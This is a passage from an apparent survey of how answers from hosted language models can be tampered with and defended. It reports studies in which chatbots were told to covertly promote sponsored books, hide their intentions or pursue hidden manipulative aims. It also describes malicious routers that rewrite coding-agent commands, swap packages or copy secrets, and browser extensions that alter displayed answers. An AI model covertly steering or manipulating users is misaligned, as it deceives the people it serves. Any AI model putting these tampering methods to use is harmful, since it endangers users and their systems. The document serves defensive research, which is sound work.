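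Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the pushy chatbot reported any bias. This fell to 14.6% when the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intentions, although fewer people then chose a sponsored book (40.7%). The main difficulty was suspecting steering at all. Among those who did, 80.1% could correctly name the promoted books with the openly pushy chatbot and 68.0% with the secretive one. Salvi and colleagues' combined score for suspecting steering and identifying the books was 17.9% for the openly pushy chatbot and 9.5% for the secretive one.

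Warnings had a limited effect. When participants knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on them, the detection score rose only to 35.1% and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a study of 179 people using a chatbot that worked adverts into its answers. Even with a disclosure on the page, 49.15% of participants noticed no adverts. People who saw adverts without a disclosure rated the answers as more credible and helpful than people who saw no adverts.

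The way researchers ask also affects the result. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants talked to assistants with hidden manipulative aims. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of the people talking to one such assistant and 28.9% of those talking to another mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, while nobody talking to a neutral assistant did. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

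The participants in these experiments had little reason to look for errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in a model's written reasoning and asked 50 participants to find them. Participants preferred reasoning organised into plans or subproblems, but simple step-by-step reasoning helped them more in finding the errors. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. A neat layout may therefore make an altered answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

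Users of coding agents get their last chance to notice a planted command when they are asked to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that people approve dangerous ones, but it suggests that approval becomes a habit. Anthropic says its automatic review matched or beat manual approval on every measure it tested, and has made it the default on several subscription plans. However, auto mode was among the settings that failed to stop planted commands when the review went through the hostile router. This failure mainly affects people who send Claude Code's traffic through someone else's router, and most subscribers probably connect to Anthropic directly.

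Tampering could be tested directly on chat users. In *Outer Limits* (2026), researchers built a browser extension that replaces the titles, text, images and comments of Reddit posts while leaving the rest of the page and its address unchanged. They warned one group of participants in advance that the content might be altered. Participants installed the extension, used the site and then rated whether the content had seemed altered. The same design would work on an assistant's web page, where the extension could change one number in an answer.

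## Signed outputs: what a signature on an answer can prove

When Liu and colleagues studied routers in April 2026, no provider enforced a check that would reveal a changed answer. Later work describes the same gap. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, August 2026), a proposed internet standard, states that model responses arrive as unattributed text. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of research on hosted models, notes that customers who buy through a reseller can't verify what it serves without some additional mechanism. This suggests that the large providers still don't sign their answers.

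*Feature Request*, a user's undated post on OpenAI's community forum, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to publish a public key, sign every reply and return the signature with the text, so that relays can't alter official answers. It also asks for a way to encrypt prompts so that only the provider can read them. The forum closed the topic automatically after 22 hours.

Customers can't solve this alone. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 published defences, including cryptographic and hardware protections against a dishonest provider or intermediary. Customers could not adopt any of those protections without the provider's cooperation. Signatures have the same limitation. A router can't forge the provider's signature, but customers have no signature to check unless the provider starts signing its answers.

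### A signed record of a question and its answer

Yongjie Guan of Zhejiang University of Technology published *AEX* in March 2026. It adds a signed record to the answers of existing model interfaces and leaves the rest of the message as it was. Suppose the user asks how many tablets they may take and the model answers "four a day". The exchange then works like this:

1. The client adds a field to its request asking for a signed record. The field can include a random value, called a nonce, and a flag that marks the record as required.
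2. The signer, which may be the provider or a gateway that the client trusts, puts the request into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting makes no difference, and computes a hash of it together with the nonce. This hash is the request digest.
3. When the model has finished, the signer computes a digest of the answer.
4. The signer signs a record containing both digests and the nonce.
5. The client computes both digests itself, from the question it sent and the answer it received, and compares them with the record. It also checks the signature against the signer's public key and checks that it trusts this signer.

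Each way of interfering makes a different check fail:

| What the router does | What the client finds |
| --- | --- |
| Changes the question | The request digest doesn't match |
| Changes the answer | The answer digest doesn't match |
| Returns an older signed answer to the same question | The nonce is wrong |
| Signs a changed answer with its own key | The client doesn't trust the signer |
| Removes the record | An unsigned answer where the client required a signed one |

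The signature has to cover the question as well as the answer. Flores points out that a router could otherwise send the provider a different question and return the genuinely signed reply, and every other check would succeed. If the router asked about half-strength tablets instead, the user would receive "eight a day" with a valid signature.

The nonce also protects privacy. Without it, the same question always produces the same digest, so someone who saw the record could hash a list of likely questions and look for a match. AEX recommends a nonce but doesn't require one, and the nonce prevents replay only if the client remembers the value it sent.

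If the "required" flag is set, an honest service returns an error when it can't sign. A dishonest router could delete the flag from the request and the signed record from the response, so protection depends on the client refusing the unsigned answer.

Some changes along the path are legitimate. A company's gateway may add policy instructions to a question or remove personal data from an answer. AEX lets the gateway sign a receipt for each change, linking the digest before it to the digest after it. The client can use these receipts to confirm that a trusted party made each change, but not that the change was sensible. The client can also exclude some fields from the request digest, or list the only fields to include. If it lists the fields to include, the digest also records which of them were absent, so a router can't insert one unnoticed.

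Guan tested a prototype on one computer with a simulator in place of the model. All 100 timed runs passed verification, and the median checking time was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. This shows that the protocol can be built and that its signatures can be checked quickly. Guan acknowledges that the test provides little evidence about performance across real networks and providers.

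### Answers that arrive in pieces

Chat assistants usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Signing each piece separately would not reveal that a router had dropped one or changed their order. AEX instead links the pieces in a chain of hashes and signs the end of the chain. In the formulas below, "||" means joining two values end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function:

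- `H_i = SHA-256(i || piece_i)`
- `chain_0 = SHA-256(request digests)`
- `chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i-1) || H_i)`

AEX also adds a fixed label to most of these inputs so that nobody can present a hash made for one purpose as a hash made for another. One request digest is of the question the client sent and the other is of the version the model received, so the two match if nobody rewrote the question.

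Suppose the answer arrives in three parts, "You may take", "four a day" and "or fewer with liver disease". Each letter in the table represents one hash value.

| | Provider | Client, if "four" became "eight" | Client, if the last piece is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chain_0 | A | A | A |
| chain_1 | B | B | B |
| chain_2 | C | X | C |
| chain_3 | D | Y | none |

The provider signs D, its value for chain_3. If a router changes the middle piece of the answer, H_2 changes, so the client computes X for chain_2 where the provider had C. The third piece is unchanged, so H_3 is the same for both. But chain_3 is computed from chain_2 as well as H_3, so the client gets Y instead of D. The provider's signature on D doesn't match Y, and the router can't produce the provider's signature for Y.

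If the router cuts off the last piece, which contains the warning about liver disease, it normally removes the signature too, because AEX attaches the signature to the final piece. The missing signature shows the client that the answer is incomplete. If the router moved the signature to the second piece, the client would compare C with D and find a mismatch. The record also gives the number of pieces as three.

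The provider can sign checkpoints partway through an answer. If C were signed, the client would know that the first two pieces were genuine and that the rest was missing, but not why. Flores notes that a dropped connection looks much the same as an attack, and requires software to report an incomplete answer separately from one whose origin it couldn't verify.

The chain doesn't stop the user from reading "eight a day" before the final signature arrives. Flores's design reduces this risk with two signatures. The first arrives before any text and covers the provider's identity, the model's name and the request digest, so the client can refuse an answer from the wrong model or to the wrong question before showing any of it. The second covers the text and can arrive only at the end, so if a router has edited the words, the client has to withdraw text that the user may already have read.

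### Signing only the actions

Luo and colleagues sign much less. Their scheme, sign-c, places a signing gateway in front of the model and a small checking program beside the user's coding agent, with the router in between. For each answer, the gateway signs four items:

`b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))`

s and t identify the session and the turn, q is the request, c is the part of the answer that the agent will act on, and H is a hash function. The function κ reduces a message to a standard form. For an answer, this form contains the finish reason, a field that shows why the model stopped, and the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments. The checking program recomputes b from what it received and lets the agent act only if everything matches. Including the session and turn prevents a router from reusing a signed action later in the conversation.

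Luo and colleagues chose this narrow scope because routers often reformat messages harmlessly. In a comparison on 439 pairs of original and altered APPS answers, signing the raw bytes made untampered answers fail verification whenever a router reordered a field. Signing the prose made every reformatted answer fail. A signature that left out the tool calls did not detect the tampering.

In replays of the earlier attacks, sign-c rejected all 353 altered APPS answers and all 58 altered Django answers, and accepted the matching originals. It also accepted all 694 honest answers that it checked on AgentDojo. If those 694 were a random sample, the true rate of false rejections could still be as high as about 0.4%. The test traffic contained reordered fields and changed spacing on one router template. It did not contain streams reassembled by a router or answers translated between providers' formats,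 so sign-c may falsely reject answers from some honest routers.

The added work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, which Luo and colleagues report as 0.0167% of the nearly 18 seconds the model needed. On an answer that took one second, it would be about 0.3%, still too little to notice.

The checking program also has to know in advance that an answer should be signed, since otherwise a router could remove the signature. In Luo and colleagues' design, the program either fetches the provider's key and signing policy directly from the provider's website or comes with them built in. A router that can't sign for the provider can then interfere only by refusing to forward the answer, which the user will notice. This protection fails if the router's operator also supplies the checking program.

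In these tests, the researchers signed with their own gateway, and no provider took part. They write that a provider or user could adopt sign-c without anyone else doing so. That seems right for a provider, but a user who installs the checking program has nothing to check until someone on the provider's side signs.

### The words a person reads

The answer "four a day" contains no tool call, so its sign-c signature would cover only an empty list of actions and the finish reason. The signature would stay valid if a router changed "four" to "eight". Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not authenticate prose. This is a reasonable choice for coding agents, because the nine malicious routers that Liu and colleagues caught were all changing commands, which sign-c is designed to stop.

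The scheme has an optional encryption layer that would protect a chat user better. It encrypts the body of each message, so the router can read only what it needs, such as the model's name. Luo and colleagues present this layer as a way to keep messages private, but it uses authenticated encryption, so the checking program would also detect any edits the router made to the prose. The protection ends at the gateway, though, and if it relies on a shared key, it gives the user no proof to show anyone else.

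AEX and Flores's proposal both sign the prose, but they tolerate different changes. An AEX signature stays valid if the spacing in the data format around the text changes. But a router that merges two pieces of a streamed answer breaks AEX's hash chain, unless the client trusts the router and the router signs a receipt. Flores's proposal signs a streamed answer as one continuous text, so the signature stays valid when a router merges pieces. For an answer sent in one go, it signs the exact bytes (after undoing any compression), so a router that changes the spacing breaks the signature. Flores accepts this because two programs that each extracted "the answer" from a response might disagree about whether it included the model's reasoning or a refusal, and one might then accept a signature that the other rejects.

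### Proposed standards and one claim of live use

Flores's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. It borrows from email, where receiving servers check a signature from the sender's domain and look up which servers may send mail for that domain. Under the proposal, each provider would have an entry in a signed register, listing its public keys, its models and the addresses allowed to serve them. The provider would also publish a record under its domain name declaring whether it signs every response. If the provider has declared that it does, the client would treat a missing signature as a failed check.

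Someone who stole the register's signing key could write a false entry for a provider, but the keys in that entry would not match the fingerprint in the provider's own domain record. An attacker would need control of both the register and the domain record. Providers that publish no fingerprint don't get this protection.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records, from the training data through the model's weights (its learned numbers) to each answer. The answer's signature would cover a hash of the text, the model's name, a hash of the weights and a nonce, and could also cover the question. The draft doesn't specify what a client should do when a signature is missing, so a router could get away with removing one unless the client had its own rule.

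| Proposal | What the signature covers | How the client knows to expect one | Reported test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEX | Question and answer | It asks for one | Simulator on one computer |
| sign-c | Tool calls and finish reason, with a hash of the request | Provider's policy, learned beforehand | Researchers' own gateway on a real router template |
| Flores | Answer, model name and a digest of the question | Signed register and domain record | None |
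| Sharif | Answer, model name, weights and optionally the question | Not specified | None |

None of these is a standard. The IETF describes Internet-Drafts as work in progress, and they lapse after six months unless renewed. Sharif's draft is dated 31 March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October. Flores's is dated 7 August 2026 and runs until 8 February 2027. It replaced *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual submission that had no place in the IETF's publication process. Flores changed the name because another draft already used the acronym. Flores filed a patent disclosure about the first version on 3 August (IETF, 2026), which could make providers more hesitant to adopt the design, depending on the licence terms.

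IETF's *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another Internet-Draft, claims that its signed tool calls were already handling production traffic in June. Like sign-c, this feature covers actions, not the text of a chat. Flores also mentions existing deployments under the proposal's former name but doesn't say who runs them.

### Replacing an algorithm

A signature is useful only while nobody can forge it. Sharif's draft uses a method called ECDSA and says that it would not withstand a quantum computer. A later version was supposed to add a method that would. AEX, sign-c and Flores's proposal use Ed25519, which depends on the same family of mathematical problems and has the same weakness.

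Signing schemes therefore need a way to replace their algorithms. Flores's draft includes a public list of permitted algorithms. The IETF's registry could add new algorithms to the list and mark old ones as deprecated. The client takes the algorithm from the provider's registered key, not from the label sent with the answer. Otherwise, once the list contained more than one algorithm, an attacker could relabel an answer so that the client checked it with the weakest one. AFiR's draft also lists a replaceable signature layer as a feature.

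### Using the model's own output as a signature

All of these schemes need the provider to add something. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, argue that models already mark their output. In nearly all current models, the last steps before choosing a token are to scale an internal list of d numbers to a fixed length and then multiply it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

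`scores = W(γ ⊙ x + β)`

Here x is the scaled list, W is the matrix, γ and β are further fixed parameters, and ⊙ means multiplying item by item. x always has the same length, so it lies on a sphere in d dimensions. The remaining steps stretch, rotate and shift this sphere into an ellipse whose shape depends on the model's parameters. To test whether a set of scores came from a particular model, a checker reverses these steps and sees whether the result has the right length.

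In tests of this method on the output of four open models, the model that had produced the scores was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before training ended.

To forge the mark, someone would have to work out the ellipse from about d(d+3)/2 of the model's outputs. For Llama 3 8B, where d is 4,096, that is about 8.4 million outputs. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would have cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the ellipse for the larger model would take thousands of years, by the researchers' rough extrapolation. The protection is still weaker than real cryptography, because the fitting time grows with the sixth power of d, whereas the work of breaking a good cryptographic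 key should grow exponentially with the key's length.

The method has little practical value for someone using a chat page, because it needs the probabilities for a large set of possible tokens and the page shows only words. At the time of the research, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave any access to these probabilities, and only for a few models. The checker also has to know the secret ellipse, and anyone who knows it can forge the mark, so the researchers suggest giving it to a trusted third party.

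The mark also doesn't link an answer to its question, or the parts of an answer to each other. An attacker could collect genuine outputs from many conversations and arrange them into a new sentence, and each output would pass the test. A provider could guard against this by keeping a database of everything its model had produced, or by using a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from the probabilities and look for inconsistencies. The researchers didn't test either defence.

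The proposal is more promising for settling disputes. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could compare the recorded probabilities with the provider's ellipse. Unlike a signed record, this evidence would exist even if the provider had never agreed to sign anything, because it comes from the model's computation.

### What a valid signature leaves open

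If the model wrongly answers "eight a day", the provider will sign that answer, and every check will succeed. The signature shows where the text came from and that nobody changed it after signing. AEX and Flores both state that this doesn't make the answer true. Flores recommends that software present a valid signature as information about the answer's source, not its correctness or safety. Users could easily take a green tick beside medical advice to mean that the advice is correct.

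A signature also doesn't prove which model ran. Flores notes that a provider can sign a false model name and the signature will still be valid. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses signed receipts for this purpose because they come from the party the customer suspects of cheating. A signature does make the provider easier to hold to account, since a customer who later discovers the substitution has a signed false statement to show.

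Signatures help more if the provider is honest and the router is not. Suppose a customer pays a router for an expensive model and the router quietly uses a cheaper one. Flores points out that the router can't forge a signature, and that the genuine one contains the cheaper model's name. Flores also notes that the router can remove the signature, but the client will notice if the provider has declared that it signs everything. Signatures would therefore expose some of the substitutions that Zhang and colleagues suspected in their study of resellers, but not swaps between versions of a model that share a name.

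The signature may show that the provider received the user's exact question, but AEX can't rule out that the provider added a hidden prompt, retrieved private documents or applied an undisclosed policy before the model answered. For example, the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment secretly promoted sponsored books, and all its answers could have been signed.

The client also has to know whose signature to expect, because a reseller can create its own key and validly sign anything with it. Flores therefore requires the client to choose the provider's register entry from its own settings, never from the answer. If the answer specified the entry, a valid signature would show only that the two match, not that the answer came from the expected provider.

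Flores's rules also invalidate every signature made with a key that the provider reports stolen, because a thief could have backdated any of them. But a provider could falsely report a theft to disown an embarrassing answer, and outsiders can't tell a false report from a true one. Flores advises clients to save a copy of the register when they check an answer they may later need as evidence.

Two other approaches are meant to show which model ran. One signs the answer inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor, which shifts trust to the chip's maker. The other, Song's, uses a mathematical proof. The provider publishes a code that fixes the model's weights and hidden prompts without revealing them. After each answer, the provider proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match that code. Anyone can check the proof, and one check took about ten milliseconds on an ordinary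 processor.

Producing a proof is much slower, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. At Song's default settings, a provider could also replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Reducing that allowance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is therefore far from practical for a large model answering millions of chats.

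### Changes after the check

Every scheme described so far protects the text between the signer and the program that checks the signature. These schemes can't protect against changes made after that check, which matters most for tampering by browser extensions.

Suppose an assistant's web page checks signatures itself. The provider signs "four a day", and the page checks the signature and displays the text with a note that it has been verified. A malicious extension then changes "four" to "eight" on the screen. The signature is still valid because it applies to the text the page received, and the note is still there. An extension could also add a convincing note to a page that doesn't check signatures at all.

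Similarly, the client computes the request digest from the question it sends, so the digest can't reveal earlier changes. If an extension rewrites the question in the text box, the client sends the altered version and stores it as the user's own. The provider's digest then matches the client's, and the signed record attributes to the user a question they never asked. The extension in LayerX's ChatGPT demonstration, which sent its own prompts, would also have received validly signed answers.

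Luo and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious software on the user's side from the attacks they consider, and AEX considers attackers on the network and in the software between client and provider. These limits are sensible for protocols designed for routers, but they mean that signatures would help developers much more than people who chat on a provider's own website. For those people, TLS already covers most of the same path, except where an employer's inspection device decrypts the traffic.

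Checking the signature outside the browser would help if the answer were also displayed there. Ordinary browser extensions could not alter text that a desktop app verified and displayed in its own window. If a separate program verified the answer but the browser still displayed it, an extension could edit the page. An altered copy of the app could skip the check, so the user would also need to know that the app was genuine.

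A saved copy of the signed answer is useful as evidence even when an extension has changed the page. A user who had taken eight tablets because of the altered page could show, without asking for the provider's logs, that the provider had sent "four a day". But someone would first have to suspect that the screen was wrong.

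## Attested relays, logs and protected history

Signing each answer requires the provider's cooperation, but other measures work without such signatures. Router operators can run part of the router in a protected enclave so that even they can't change the messages. Customers can screen or record the commands that reach them. Providers can protect the earlier turns of a conversation without signing anything a customer could check. Employers can control which browser extensions their staff install.

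### AEGIS

AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, splits a router in two. The code that carries messages runs in an enclave. Logins, the choice of provider account and billing stay on the operator's ordinary server, called the host. Suppose a user asks again how many tablets they may take:

1. The operator has already published the source code of the message-carrying part, with a recipe that produces the same program every time, and has entered the release in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
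2. The user, or a coding agent working for them, has read the code, built the program and kept its measurement, a hash of the finished program.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the user's machine sends the enclave a random value. The enclave returns an attestation, a document signed by the hardware platform. It contains the random value, the measurement of the program the enclave is running and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
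4. If all three are right, the user's program sends the question. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The enclave decrypts the question, asks the host which provider account to use and forwards the question unchanged. It takes the provider's address from a list built into the measured program, so the host can't redirect the text to a server of its own.
6. The answer comes back through the enclave unchanged, and the host receives the token counts for billing.

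The host handles only encrypted text, so an operator trying to change "four a day" to "eight a day" would have no readable words to edit. The encryption protects the whole message, whereas sign-c covers only an agent's actions. It also protects each piece of a streamed answer as it arrives, while an AEX signature normally comes with the last piece.

### What the tests of AEGIS covered

Xie and colleagues tried the four attacks that Liu and colleagues described: rewriting a command, substituting a malicious software package, attacking only under certain conditions, and copying secrets from the traffic. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The tests checked whether the operator still had a particular ability, so the result isn't a detection rate that might fall on a larger sample. The researchers also tried to interfere through the channel between host and enclave,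 for example by naming an unknown provider, but the enclave rejected these attempts.

They proved a bound as well. The chance that the user's program accepts an altered answer is at most the sum of three other chances:

`P(altered answer accepted) ≤ P(enclave fails) + P(first connection fails) + P(second connection fails)`

The first connection runs from the user to the enclave and the second from the enclave to the provider. If the hardware and the encryption work, all three chances are negligible. But the proof assumes the code forwards text unchanged. The researchers tested this with awkward inputs, such as very large messages and unusual encodings, and left formal verification for future work.

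The trusted code is 851 lines long, which is short enough to read. By a broader count it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative. In a small trial, the researchers planted ten errors to test whether coding agents could review the code. Codex found eight, Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is weak evidence that agents would catch deliberate deception, because a dishonest operator would try to disguise an error. The 851 lines exclude the enclave toolkit, the base image and the compiler, which users also have to trust.

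AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a short message. The same code outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about two. The delay grew with message size, reaching 183 milliseconds at 4 MB. Users would not notice the delay in a chat, where the model takes a second or more to reply.

### What AEGIS assumes

The design assumes an honest provider and sound enclave hardware. It does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces such as a processor's timing. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon instead of the router's operator. That seems a clear improvement for someone who bought access from an anonymous reseller, but a smaller one for a company that already trusts its own gateway team.

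The honest-provider assumption can extend to intermediaries. One of the three services tested was OpenRouter, which is itself a router. A question sent there is protected only until it reaches OpenRouter, which reads it and passes it on. To protect a question through a chain of resellers, every router would have to run in an enclave and check the next one, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

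Besides token counts, the host can see the size and timing of each encrypted piece, and which account and provider handled the request. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can reconstruct text from such patterns in a streamed answer, and that a router's operator is especially well placed to do so. Padding the pieces to a uniform size would hide their lengths, but the prototype doesn't do this. AEGIS therefore gives stronger protection against tampering than against eavesdropping.

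Adoption may be the hardest problem. The operators of the nine malicious routers in the market study would have no reason to install AEGIS. AEGIS lets an honest operator prove what its router does, but this helps customers only if they avoid operators who offer no proof.

### Checking the route and the bill

AEGIS leaves the choice of account to the host. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, want customers to be able to check that choice and the bill as well. In their design, the customer sends a contract with each request, listing the permitted providers and the conditions for switching between them. Code in an enclave enforces the contract and signs a record at the end. Suppose the contract requires provider A and allows provider B only after a temporary failure at A:

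| What happened | Customer's check |
| --- | --- |
| A answered | Passes |
| A timed out, then B answered | Passes |
| B answered without A being tried | Fails |
| A failed permanently, then B answered | Fails |
| A timed out, then B answered from an address not in the contract | Fails |

The record also gives an expected charge, which the customer can recompute:

`charge = (input rate × new input + cached rate × cached input + output rate × output) / 1,000,000`

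The rates are prices per million tokens, and cached input is text the provider has already processed and bills at a lower rate. A gateway can't inflate the charge without invalidating the signature, but the token counts come from the provider, so the check can't detect miscounting by the provider.

This design does more work inside the enclave than AEGIS does, because the protected code builds each provider's request, and customers have to trust that code. There is also less evidence for it. The prototype completed 30 live requests on Nitro Enclaves, but each had only one permitted route, so the live run did not test the rules for switching between routes.

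### Phala's receipts

Phala already runs a gateway in enclaves that signs a receipt for each exchange, so the model's provider doesn't need to sign one. Phala's verification software first checks the gateway's attestation and ties the encrypted connection to a key named in it. After the answer arrives, the software fetches the receipt, checks the signature and compares the hashes in the receipt with hashes of the exact bytes the client sent and received. It then examines the evidence for whichever service behind the gateway handled the request.

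Xie and colleagues criticise existing attested gateways, including Phala's, for checking only after the client has sent its text. Phala's current documentation puts the gateway check first, but the criticism does apply to customers with ordinary software, which performs none of these checks. To get the checks, customers have to choose Phala's verifier or its local proxy.

Phala acknowledges other limits. The receipt's statement about the service behind the gateway is only the gateway's own claim until the customer examines the evidence, and the amount of evidence varies by provider. A successful check shows that the gateway is running a reviewed version only if the customer has independently obtained a list of acceptable versions. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent's tools or any browser automation. Phala's service is good evidence that attested receipts can work in a product, but it doesn't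 show whether customers check them.

### Screening commands on the user's side

Customers of an ordinary router can still inspect what arrives. Liu and colleagues tested three ways to do this, and Crosley reports the detailed figures:

| Defence | Rewritten commands | Replaced packages | Attacks with a trigger | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
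| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | None |

The policy gate blocks any command that downloads from an unapproved domain or installs an unapproved package. Liu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 malicious ones. All the false alarms were downloads from mirror sites missing from the approved list. But when they simulated an attacker who knew about the gate, every sample got through. The gate does not block a harmful command that relies only on approved sources or on files already on the machine.

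The 100% is probably a best case even against attackers who don't know about the gate. Liu and colleagues generated their samples with scripts and tested the gate on two kinds of attack that it was designed to catch. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that any allowlist also assumes the agent is acting on the answer the provider produced.

A gate also has to work every time. Crosley warns that if a checking program in Claude Code crashes or runs too long, Claude Code does not block the command, and in a session with automatic approval the command runs. A mistyped file path can disable the gate without warning.

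Anomaly screening scores each command on features such as risky shell patterns. If an agent ran 200 harmless commands in a day, a 6.7% false alarm rate would produce about 13 false alarms. When Liu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1%, the screening caught only 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost no replaced packages, since an install command with one package name changed looks much like any other. They recommend using screening mainly to decide which commands a person should review first.

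The append-only log stores each request and response with the router's address and a hash, at about 1.26 KB per entry. A team that later learns a router was hostile can use the log to find which sessions and passwords passed through it. The log does not prevent attacks, and it records answers as they arrive, including any alterations.

These defences do little to protect someone reading an answer. The gate and the screening check commands, so they would let "eight a day" through. The log would at least preserve what the user received, so an investigator could compare it with the provider's records.

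### Who keeps the conversation

If a router changes "four" to "eight" on the way to the user, the false number may also reach the model's context, depending on who keeps the history:

| | Client resends earlier turns | Provider stores earlier turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model wrote | Four a day | Four a day |
| User saw | Eight a day | Eight a day |
| Model's context for the next reply | Eight a day | Four a day |

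Storing the conversation history at the provider keeps the false number out of the model's context, but the user still believes it. If the model's next answer mentions the limit of four, the user might notice the contradiction, unless the router changes that answer too.

OpenAI supports both arrangements. Its stored conversations aren't subject to the 30-day limit on saved responses, and the client can continue them from another device. Customers can also look up saved responses in OpenAI's dashboard, so someone with their own account could compare the saved answer with the one on their screen without involving the router. Someone who bought access from a reseller usually can't, because the account belongs to the reseller.

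The model may not have written every assistant message in a stored conversation. Software with access to the account can add up to 20 items at a time, and OpenAI states that messages in the assistant's role are "presumed to have been generated by the model". Storage therefore protects old turns from a party that can only alter traffic, but much less from one that controls the account.

Anthropic's message threads protect the history only briefly because they expire after five idle minutes. A user who returns later presumably depends on the client's copy again. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic introduced threads on 2 November 2026 and deletes each one within an hour of its last use.

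### Signed reasoning

Anthropic does sign one part of Claude's output. Newer Claude models usually reason before they answer, and the programming interface returns this reasoning as a "thinking block". Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that the block's signature field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Any readable text beside it is only a summary. When the client sends the block back, Anthropic uses the signature to verify that Claude produced it. This protects the reasoning from everyone outside Anthropic, including the customer. But only Anthropic can check the signature, and it covers the reasoning, not the answer, so a user can't use it to verify that "eight a day" is genuine.

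On its latest models, Anthropic also ties each thinking block to the content before it. *Preserved thinking*, from the same documentation, lists that content as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed when a later request includes the block, that request either fails with an error or goes ahead without the block, depending on the settings.

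In the example, Claude reasons about the first question, answers "four a day", and later reasons about the follow-up. The first thinking block doesn't cover the answer because it comes before it. The second covers the version of the answer that Anthropic received with the follow-up. The check can therefore catch someone who rewrites the answer later in the conversation, but not a router that changed it on first delivery. It also can't work if the history contains no thinking blocks, and Anthropic lets clients leave out old ones when no tools are involved.

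The purpose of the check makes these gaps less surprising. Anthropic's help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, presents it as a defence against distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's output to train another. A customer could get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. The check is therefore aimed at customers, and any protection from routers is a side effect. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the check applies to every account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

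The change also affects honest routers. On several of these models, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If a router spreads one conversation over unrelated accounts, Anthropic drops the blocks without returning an error, and Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. OpenRouter warns customers that edits to the history can cause errors with Fable 5.1, though enforcement varies on its service.

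OpenAI's newer interface also returns encrypted reasoning by default, and customers who keep their own history are supposed to send that reasoning back with the rest of the output. OpenAI's guide to conversation history does not describe any check that this reasoning belongs with the messages around it.

### The end of prefill in newer Claude models

In 2025 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefill for skipping introductions, enforcing a format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models reject a request that ends with a partly written assistant turn, so neither a developer nor a router can write the opening words of the model's next reply.

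Earlier assistant turns can still contain words that Claude never wrote, and Anthropic's guide to preserved thinking even explains how to include a turn written by another company's model. Claude may or may not notice such words, which researchers have tested separately. Blocking edits to the history wouldn't fully solve this. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that chat models of the time could mistake text inside a user's new message for earlier turns.

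| Measure | What it protects | From whom | What stays exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's stored conversations | Earlier turns | Anyone who can only alter traffic | New questions and answers; additions by whoever controls the account |
| Anthropic's message threads | Earlier turns while the thread lasts | Anyone who can only alter traffic | New questions and answers; history after the thread expires |
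| Signature on thinking blocks | Claude's reasoning | Everyone outside Anthropic | Questions and answers |
| Prefix check | Everything before a returned thinking block | Anyone who edits it after Claude wrote the block | The latest answer; histories without thinking blocks |
| Rejection of prefill | The start of the next reply | Anyone who can edit the request | Earlier assistant turns |

Like signatures, these measures can't detect changes that a browser extension makes on the page.

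### Controls in the browser

Employers have the strongest controls over extensions. An administrator who manages a company's copies of Chrome can block every extension that isn't on an approved list and keep extensions off particular websites. An employer could allow an ad blocker, for example, but bar it from the assistant's page. Barring extensions from that page would have stopped most of the reported chat-copying extensions from reaching conversations there. Microsoft found activity from two such extensions in more than 20,000 organisations, which suggests that many employers don't use these controls strictly.

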